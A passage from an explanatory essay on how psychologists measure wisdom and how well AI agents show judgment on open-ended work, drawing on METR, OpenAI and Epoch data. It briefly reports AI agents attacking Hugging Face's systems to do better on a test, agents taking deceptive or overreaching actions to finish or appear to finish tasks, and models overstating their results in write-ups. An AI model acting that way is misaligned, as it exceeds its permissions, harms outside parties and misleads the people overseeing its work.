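Now suppose a drug company pays the doctor for every patient he recruits to a trial. He might know as much as the honest doctor and read the patient just as well, but use her fear to get her to sign up. Aristotle would call him clever, and the two doctors might score the same on an ability test.

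### How psychologists made wisdom measurable

The best-known test comes from the Max Planck Institute in Berlin. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. Their team gives people a dilemma about someone they don't know, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and asks what one could consider and do. People think aloud, and trained judges rate the transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

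- knowledge of facts about human life
- knowledge of strategies for dealing with it
- attention to context, such as a person's age and culture
- tolerance of different values
- recognising and managing uncertainty

The team generally calls an answer wise only if it scores high on all five, for example above 5 on each. Clinical psychologists, who discuss such problems for a living, scored higher than comparable professionals but still averaged only 3.8. Scores did not vary with age between about 25 and 75. People scored almost one standard deviation higher if they first talked the problem over with someone close to them and then had time to think. Imagining such a conversation also helped.

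Igor Grossmann and colleagues see wisdom as a way of reasoning about conflicts. They give people a detailed story, such as a letter to an advice column, and ask how they expect the conflict to develop and why. Trained coders then score whether the answer considers other people's perspectives, admits the limits of one's knowledge, allows for change and several possible outcomes, and looks for compromise and a resolution.

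Robert Sternberg's balance theory puts more emphasis on goals. In his account, a wise person uses knowledge for the common good by balancing their own interests against those of others and of society, and the short term against the long term. They also judge whether to adapt to a situation, change it or leave it. The theory fits the doctor's problem well, but it is harder to score. Baltes and Staudinger described it in 2000 as largely theoretical, and none of the eight wisdom measures in the field's main statistical review is based on it.

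The review *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined 16 articles and unpublished projects that compared wisdom with intelligence.

| Wisdom measure | Correlation with intelligence tests |
|---|---|
| Berlin test | 0.22 |
| Grossmann's test | 0.05 |
| Questionnaires in which people describe themselves | 0.03 |
| All measures together | 0.12 |

The figures for Grossmann's test and the questionnaires could easily be due to chance. Even the Berlin correlation is weak. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, would on average do better than only 67% of people on the Berlin test and 54% on Grossmann's. Dong and colleagues also found that wisdom correlates more with acquired knowledge (0.21) than with reasoning on unfamiliar problems (0.07).

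Unreliable scoring can make a correlation look weaker than it is. In *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013), pairs of trained students rated the same Berlin answers, and their ratings correlated at between 0.47 and 0.72, depending on the criterion. But unreliable scoring can't explain most of the gap between wisdom and intelligence. If the wisdom scores had a reliability of 0.7 and the intelligence scores 0.9, the true correlation would be about 0.28 instead of the observed 0.22.

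A bigger problem is that wisdom tests have what Glück and colleagues call "surprisingly low" correlations with each other. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* attributes this to the tests covering different components of wisdom. Mental tests correlate well enough for psychologists to speak of a general factor, g, but a high score on one wisdom test is a poor guide to the score on another. A weak correlation with intelligence therefore shows that these particular tests measure something else, which may or may not be wisdom.

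The tests also do a poor job of measuring the good goals that Aristotle required. One study in *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six wisdom measures with people's values, such as benevolence and power. Three of the measures had no significant correlation with any of the values. Baltes and Staudinger wrote that they were considering adding a criterion for whether a person uses wisdom for the good of themselves and others. Without such a criterion, the dishonest doctor could do well on the Berlin test.

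### Intelligent people who reason badly

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued, most fully in his 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, that intelligent people often think irrationally, and that IQ tests don't detect this because they measure how well people reason when they have to, not whether they do so unprompted. One of his examples is this puzzle: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one?

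More than 80% of people answer that there is no way to tell, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Anne is married. The right answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people can work this out once someone tells them to consider both cases, but Stanovich reports that people with high IQs are only slightly more likely to do it on their own. He also found that intelligent people are almost as likely as others to judge evidence by whether it supports their own side.

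Both are failures of *metacognition*, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. The solver can check two cases but doesn't notice that the problem requires it.

### The case that AI lacks metacognition

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI has become smarter but not correspondingly wiser, and that it mainly lacks metacognition. Their co-authors include Grossmann and the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and Yoshua Bengio.

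Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as a way to handle problems that calculation can't solve. The values at stake may have no common scale, as with honesty and kindness in the doctor's case. The choice may change what a person wants, or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. People manage such problems with rules of thumb, such as "put family first", and with stories about what might happen. These strategies can conflict or fail, so they need supervision, which involves three tasks: finding the information a strategy requires, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking that the result makes sense.

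One example is a world-class cardiologist who asks a junior colleague for advice because the colleague knows the patient's history better. "Trust your own judgment" and "trust whoever knows more" are both good rules, and her wisdom lies in seeing which one applies.

As evidence that AI lacks this, Johnson and colleagues point out that models invent answers when they should admit ignorance, and that they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The studies they cite date from 2024, before today's agents, so they can't show how large the weakness is now. The team still held this view in 2026, when the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* repeated that wisdom was not keeping pace with capability.

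Their proposed test would start with tasks that psychologists use on people. Because those tasks may be in the models' training data, researchers would write new, much more detailed ones. People would score the reasoning as well as the decision, though other models could do the scoring if their ratings matched people's. Some tasks should be about the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

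They also suggest ways to build wiser systems. Developers could train a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, then separately train it to act humbly. A system could pause when its confidence falls below a set level, then try again or look for outside confirmation. It could keep track of which sources have misled it, or submit its reasoning to a separate "auditor" model. Engineers can try each of these, which makes the proposal more useful than a general call for wise AI.

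But better metacognition would not turn cleverness into wisdom in Aristotle's sense. A skilled fraudster knows what he doesn't know, sees things from his victim's point of view and adapts his story to the situation. Johnson and colleagues reply in part that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good, and they hope the same would be true of AI. The evidence for that link comes from studies of people, who also have upbringings, friends and reputations, so the link may not hold for AI. Their paper lists the possible misuse of wise AI as an open question.

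### How language models do on tests of judgment

Language models have scored well on tests of emotional intelligence, an ability close to wisdom. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

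An earlier study, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), compared five chatbots with 276 people, and three of the chatbots did significantly better. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, the test has 12 scenarios with four possible actions each, and test-takers pick the ones that a panel of 109 experts rated best and worst. A high score therefore means agreeing with the experts about options that someone else has written, whereas the doctor has no such list to choose from.

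People also like models' moral advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments. In the first, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as more morally correct and trustworthy than explanations by other participants. In the second, people preferred GPT-4o's advice to an ethics expert's. These ratings measure how convincing the advice was to readers who did not have to live with the consequences.

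*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) compared models with professional planners. Its expert panel found that the models mentioned the relevant considerations and cited suitable literature, but consistently described the answers as lacking "practical wisdom" or "professional sense". The paper lists other things planners do, such as recognising who holds power in a community and building trust, and argues that no amount of text could replace experience in real institutions. It says that this kind of knowledge resists computation "by definition". The panel's verdict is evidence about the models tested, but the claim about text is not a result of the experiment.

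*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) examined how four models respond when people ask them to judge everyday conflicts. All four complied at least partly every time, and no answer said that a language model couldn't make such a judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit opinion in 65% of its answers, while the other three more often offered perspectives without a verdict. Each model expressed uncertainty frequently in more than half of its answers, which would earn credit for humility on Grossmann's test. But one of them also made frequent statements about beliefs and feelings in 68% of its answers, compared with 18% for GPT-4.1 Mini. One example, "They didn't mean to hurt or disappoint you", confidently describes the intentions of someone known only from the user's account.

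Some scoring rules directly reward answers for sounding wise. In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an AI judge based 15% of an answer's total score on "wisdom depth", which covered philosophical understanding, nuance and links to broader human values. Another 15% was for an empathetic tone. On these two criteria, the doctor would score higher for giving a thoughtful speech about mortality than for fetching the patient's daughter.

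Models are good at such speeches. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that all eight readily recognised famous dilemmas, named the relevant philosophical traditions and mostly reasoned alike. They also apologised for their limitations, praised the question and invited further discussion. The paper warns that this trained politeness can make it hard to see where the moral analysis ends. Asking models to describe their own character would probably not help. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that the results of such measurements come mostly from the method.

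### Is wisdom just more capability?

If wisdom is expertise, as the Berlin group holds, AI should be able to acquire it. Experts learn from practice and from other people. Baltes and Staudinger call individuals "weak" carriers of wisdom. They regard it as a product of whole cultures, stored in constitutions, religious texts and autobiographies as well as in minds. A language model has trained on far more of these texts than anyone could read. The link between wisdom scores and acquired knowledge also suggests that AI could learn wisdom. Even Aristotle advised people to listen to the sayings of the old and experienced, which would be pointless if their experience couldn't be passed on.

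*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) rejects the idea that wisdom is intelligence with more computing power and data. It argues that training on people's preferences teaches a model to agree and reassure, because people often reward this more than correction. A frightened patient, for example, might give her highest rating to a doctor who said the scan was probably fine. The paper also argues that an agent without lasting memory can't remember its failures, so it can't learn from regret.

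These are good objections to some ways of training AI, but they don't show that wisdom can't be trained. Developers can give an agent a memory, and they can collect ratings from patients a year later instead of the same afternoon. The harder problem is that useful feedback on such decisions is slow and incomplete. The doctor never finds out how the conversation he didn't have would have gone, so a model trained on his records couldn't learn it from them. Practical wisdom therefore takes much more time and effort to learn than mathematics, where a program can check a proof in minutes. People have the same difficulty, which may be why getting older doesn't reliably make them wiser.

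Others think wisdom requires personal experience of life. Knowledge at Wharton reports that people's preference for human advice falls a lot once they see how good the AI's answers are, but one of the researchers, Christian Terwiesch, still thinks people want advice from "somebody who has suffered, who has loved". That may be a reason to want a human adviser even if the AI's advice is just as good. It would be a reason to expect worse advice from an AI only if suffering teaches something that people cannot write down. The planning study's panel suggests that people cannot write down some professional knowledge, or at least that the models hadn't learned it.

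Having a stake in the outcome doesn't obviously improve judgment. The Financial Gazette describes Solomon's paradox, the finding that people tend to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. They do better with their own problems when they imagine discussing them as an outside observer would. An AI is always an outsider in this sense. A stake may matter more for whether an adviser can be trusted. Johnson and colleagues note that people can rely on each other's promises partly because breaking them brings guilt and a bad reputation. A doctor who will see a patient again next week therefore has a reason to be honest that a model may lack.

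The requirement of good ends is the hardest one for the capability view, because ends are not abilities. Making the dishonest doctor more intelligent would only make him better at recruiting patients. Training can influence a model's aims as well as its abilities, so it may also produce good ends. But Johnson and colleagues warn that an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons, and a more capable model can produce pleasing answers more easily, whatever its aims. Predictions of superintelligence are about cleverness. If Aristotle was right, an AI could be better than every human at every task on a long list, including the Berlin test, and still not be practically wise.

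### Wise answers and wise actions

Like a high IQ score, a wise answer is better evidence about a person than about a language model. Most people need years of living to acquire fluent moral language, while models get it from text. As an invented example, suppose that a wise person gives a wise-sounding answer to a dilemma 95% of the time and an unwise person does so 20% of the time. Such an answer would raise the probability that someone is wise from 50% to 83%. Now suppose that a wise model also gives such an answer 95% of the time, but an unwise model does so 90% of the time because it has read thousands of them. The same answer would then raise the probability only from 50% to 51%.

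Even in people, the evidence that wise answers lead to wise behaviour is weaker than one might hope. Dong and colleagues found that scores on the performance tests, including the Berlin test and Grossmann's, had almost no correlation with agreeableness (0.04) or conscientiousness (−0.01). So people who give wise answers do not, on average, describe themselves as noticeably kinder or more reliable. These self-reported traits are only a rough guide to conduct, but one would expect some correlation if wise answers usually led to wise behaviour.

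Aristotle said that people who judge well what should be done, but don't act on it, have "understanding", which only judges, while practical wisdom "issues commands". This difference matters more now that models act. Most models, if asked in a chat, would presumably say that an agent should not break into another company's computers to do better on a test, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

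A written dilemma is also easier than a real one because it tells the person or model answering it that there is a problem and which facts matter, whereas the doctor has to notice for himself that his patient has stopped listening. A better test would give an AI agent a job and let it find the dilemma itself. For example, the agent might manage messages for a simulated clinic, with permission to release test results as soon as they arrive. Late one Friday, the frightened patient's scan result comes in, and the clinic will have no doctor in until Monday. Without asking the agent for its views on honesty or compassion, the testers record whether it sends the result, holds it back or tries to reach the doctor on call, and what it does when the patient writes on Saturday to ask if there is any news.

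## Judgment on open-ended work

A task is *verifiable* if a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. No program can do that when an agent has to break bad news to a patient, and much ordinary professional work is also hard to check, though less so. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI both published data on how AI handles less verifiable work. Most of the data come from AI research. Forecasts of rapid self-improvement depend on AI acquiring good judgment about which ideas to pursue in that field.

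### Why verifiable tasks improve first

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, credits this method with AI's gains in coding and mathematics. It adds that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

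Slow feedback limits how many attempts a model can learn from. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in 100 attempts. A company can run 10,000 attempts at once and test the programs automatically, giving the model about 100 successes to learn from by the evening. If each attempt is instead a research direction that takes a team six months to explore, even ten attempts are a big investment. At the same success rate, there is about a 90% chance that all ten fail, leaving the model no successes to learn from.

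Inaccurate feedback is a separate problem. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good. A proof checker accepts only correct proofs, so every answer it rewards is good. A human judge who approves 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones will approve 6 good and 36 bad out of every 100, so only one in seven rewarded answers is good. The model can still learn from this judge, but slowly, and it will also learn whatever made the bad answers appealing.

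Automatic checks can go wrong too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It also says that agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary's actions.

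Benchmarks tend to favor the same kinds of tasks as training does. Most use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, because researchers can score these with less effort. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks have these traits. Benchmark scores therefore reflect the kind of work that training improves most, and they may rise faster than ability at other work.

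Judgment could still improve. Models learn from a lot of text in which people explain their decisions. A habit learned in programming, such as testing an assumption before relying on it, may also carry over to other work, though how much carries over is an empirical question.

### METR's judgment tasks

In their update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of what AI can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

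The evaluation task is close to METR's daily work. A good design has to measure something that matters, distinguish between strong and weak models, and be hard to cheat on. It may take months of use to find out whether a design does all this, so the researchers' scores are predictions. They are probably good predictions, since few people have more experience with such tests.

Models did worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluation designs useful, but also that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 have reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to want to use it.

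The result "none useful" would mean more if we also knew the success rate for people. If only one in ten of an experienced researcher's ideas for an evaluation were useful, a batch of ten would still have a 35% chance of containing no useful ones. The change over the year is more informative because it compares models with earlier models. But a move from clearly below a bar to borderline above it shows only the direction of change and can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

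Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said that fully understanding the results would take much more work.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has data on real work instead of test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

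| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI sorted the tasks by estimated human effort, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. To judge success, METR's older tests use a program to check the result, while OpenAI estimates whether the agent completed the work without human intervention. Errors in either of OpenAI's estimates would make the comparison with METR less reliable. OpenAI used the same updated method for both months, so a change of method shouldn't explain the rise.

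A change in which tasks researchers delegate might explain the rise in the success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones, and never improve. If 26% of the tasks that researchers delegate in March are clear, the overall success rate is 23%. If the researchers learn what agents are good at, and 72% of the tasks they delegate in October are clear, the rate rises to 46%.

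The published figures could also understate the improvement. If agents had improved enough to succeed at 90% of clear tasks and 40% of vague ones, and researchers had responded by making only 12% of their tasks clear, the October rate would again be 46%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. Giving a fixed sample of the March tasks to the October agents would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks.

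The agents' success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated their success rate at 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This difference doesn't fit a simple division between verifiable work and judgment, because deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy seems to take at least as much judgment as writing code. The coding tasks may have been longer or required more knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

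Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company had announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a failure rate of about two-thirds on tasks of four to eight hours, because the November figures cover whatever researchers delegated, not just well-defined tasks, and count only unaided success.

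An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if its failures are easy to spot. If two independent attempts at a task each had a 46% chance of success, at least one would succeed 71% of the time, though somebody would need to be able to tell which. This may partly explain why researchers value the agents so highly. In a survey of 101 people, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.

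The same researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. These are impressions from interviews at a company with an interest in the answer, though that interest makes the criticism of the agents more credible.

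### Naam's comparison with the charts

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that figures like OpenAI's discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He compares each company's internal 80% horizon with the horizon implied by the same model's score on the Epoch index, and gets ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the best AI on 1 September, the index implies a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. The original AI 2027 scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114.

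He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. He does not blame the forecasters, who did not have this data when they built their models, but thinks they should now update.

OpenAI's two success rates allow a rough check. If every task in a band is treated as lying at the band's midpoint (2.8 hours or 5.7 hours, on a logarithmic scale), METR's curve passes through both points for each month and gives these horizons:

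| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, and it has barely grown since March, which supports his second claim. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the four months on METR's chart. Whether real work is falling further behind therefore depends on the reliability level. The 50% figures deserve more trust, because the 80% horizon of 16 minutes is far shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks used to calculate it. The 80% horizon grew so little because the agents improved more on the long tasks than on the short ones, which flattens the curve.

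One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. His largest numbers depend on converting the index into hours, but a large gap remains without the conversion. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, about 15 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. ErnestScribbler estimates the plausible effect of errors in METR's human times at a factor of 2.3, which is too small to explain the gap.

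A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that Naam has data for. At 5 index points per doubling, it would need a lead of about 25 points to make up a factor of 33, which is nearly two years of progress at the older pace. Its best public model led by 5 points in early November, and OpenAI had roughly caught up within a week or so. Unreleased models could be further ahead. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervise, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's. Naam calls Anthropic irresponsible for withholding better data, including what it redacted from METR's assessment.

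The third objection, which seems the most serious, is that some of the work researchers delegate can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the idea is wrong or the necessary data don't exist. Suppose this is true of 15% of tasks at every length. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks. If its success curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, this makes its 80% horizon five times shorter, while its 50% horizon falls by only a third. METR removes broken tasks where it can, so this affects its horizons much less.

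Differences in context could matter as much. METR's testers are new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. If newcomers need five times as long, a 2-hour task at OpenAI would count as a 10-hour task on METR's scale. Together with the 15% of impossible tasks, that would account for a factor of 25, most of Naam's 33, without any weakness in the agents' judgment. The 15% and the factor of five are invented, but neither is far-fetched.

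Naam is right about the practical point that nobody should read "a horizon of 26 hours" as a description of what an agent can be trusted to do in an office. Impossible tasks don't entirely excuse the agents, either, because noticing that an assignment is impossible and saying so is one of the more valuable parts of a good researcher's judgment.

### Tests of original research

Two studies looked at whether AI can do research that people have not already done for it. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results.

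This task had a measurable outcome, so the models could tell whether an idea worked, but each test cost money and they had to decide which experiments were worth running. The overstated write-ups suggest that they also judged the strength of their own evidence poorly. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their improvement may show better recall more than better invention. It is perhaps more telling that they still didn't fully solve the task when they knew what to aim for.

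Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that researchers had already investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please about their own subject. But the agents showed the pattern that OpenAI's researchers described, competent execution with weak judgment about what would make a convincing result.

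Medicine gives a different impression. In a study that Microsoft published in Science in October, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports how often each reached the right diagnosis:

| Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
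| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases. Diagnosis requires judgment in a fairly strong sense, because a diagnostician has to decide what to ask next when information is incomplete and tests have costs. The system's lead is too large to be noise, but it might be smaller against specialists, to whom a generalist would normally refer a very hard case. A simulated patient also has a single correct diagnosis, and the system can get all the information it needs by asking. The study doesn't test how to tell a patient the diagnosis, or whether to treat her at all.

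AI's proofs of famous open problems are even stronger evidence against the idea that it lacks judgment. There are far too many possible lines of argument to find a deep proof by trying them all, so whoever or whatever is looking for one has to pick out the promising ones. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). A human mathematician who found that counterexample would be credited with excellent taste in choosing which ideas to pursue.

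Mathematics gives the fastest feedback on taste. A model can practise on vast numbers of problems whose solutions a program can check, and it can discard a failed idea within minutes. Errors that get past the checks also tend to be found quickly. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on 6 October and had withdrawn three manuscripts by the next day because of a sign error. By contrast, a laboratory may need a year to find out that it chose the wrong research direction.

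So AI can acquire at least some kinds of judgment to a superhuman standard. It has done so in fields where people can collect many cases with known answers. In the research tests, by contrast, the models had to rely on a few expensive experiments or satisfy experts who judged the work without an answer key.

### Will the gap last?

Open-ended work may lag behind the benchmarks by some months and otherwise follow the same course. OpenAI's figures at 50% reliability fit this fairly well. The 2.2 hours for October 2026 is almost the same as the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5, released in August 2025. On this rough comparison, real work at OpenAI is about 14 months behind METR's tasks. METR's evaluation designs have also improved within a year, and the researchers say the agents' contributions to new ideas have too.

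The agents may instead have enough judgment but lack context and tools. A capable new hire would also fail at much of what OpenAI's researchers delegate in their first week, because they wouldn't know which earlier experiments had failed or whom to ask for access. If this is the main problem, agents should improve sharply once they can read a team's past discussions and remember their own mistakes, even if the underlying model stays the same. Missing context and tools might explain why the agents did so badly at serving code, but they are a poor explanation for the results on philosophical arguments, which come with most of what one needs to judge them. They also don't explain Epoch AI's test, in which the models could run their own experiments and chose badly.

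The argument for a lasting gap is that models may need thousands of scored examples to learn each new kind of judgment. If so, they will stay behind wherever such examples take years to produce, and more computing power won't shorten that time. But a scientist may complete only a few dozen projects in a career and still develop good judgment, so learning from so little feedback is possible. It is not known whether today's training methods can do it. The tests that AI failed involved two training runs of invention, two research papers and a set of evaluation designs. That is too little evidence to establish a permanent limit, and newer models have already overtaken those used in the first two.

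A lag of roughly a year seems the best explanation for most of the gap in AI research, though missing context makes the lag look longer. This explanation is less convincing for work such as running a company or setting a country's foreign policy, where nobody has a stock of solved cases and the results of a decision may never be clear. Forecasts that AI will do most AI research in 2027 could still come true despite a one-year lag, but with less room for error than the benchmark charts suggest.

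METR (2026) had already begun to rely on less tidy tests in September, when it examined Claude Mythos 5.1 with a benchmark of conceptual argument and a task in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. For evaluation design, an even better test of whether the models' judgment has improved is whether METR's staff start using the models' designs.
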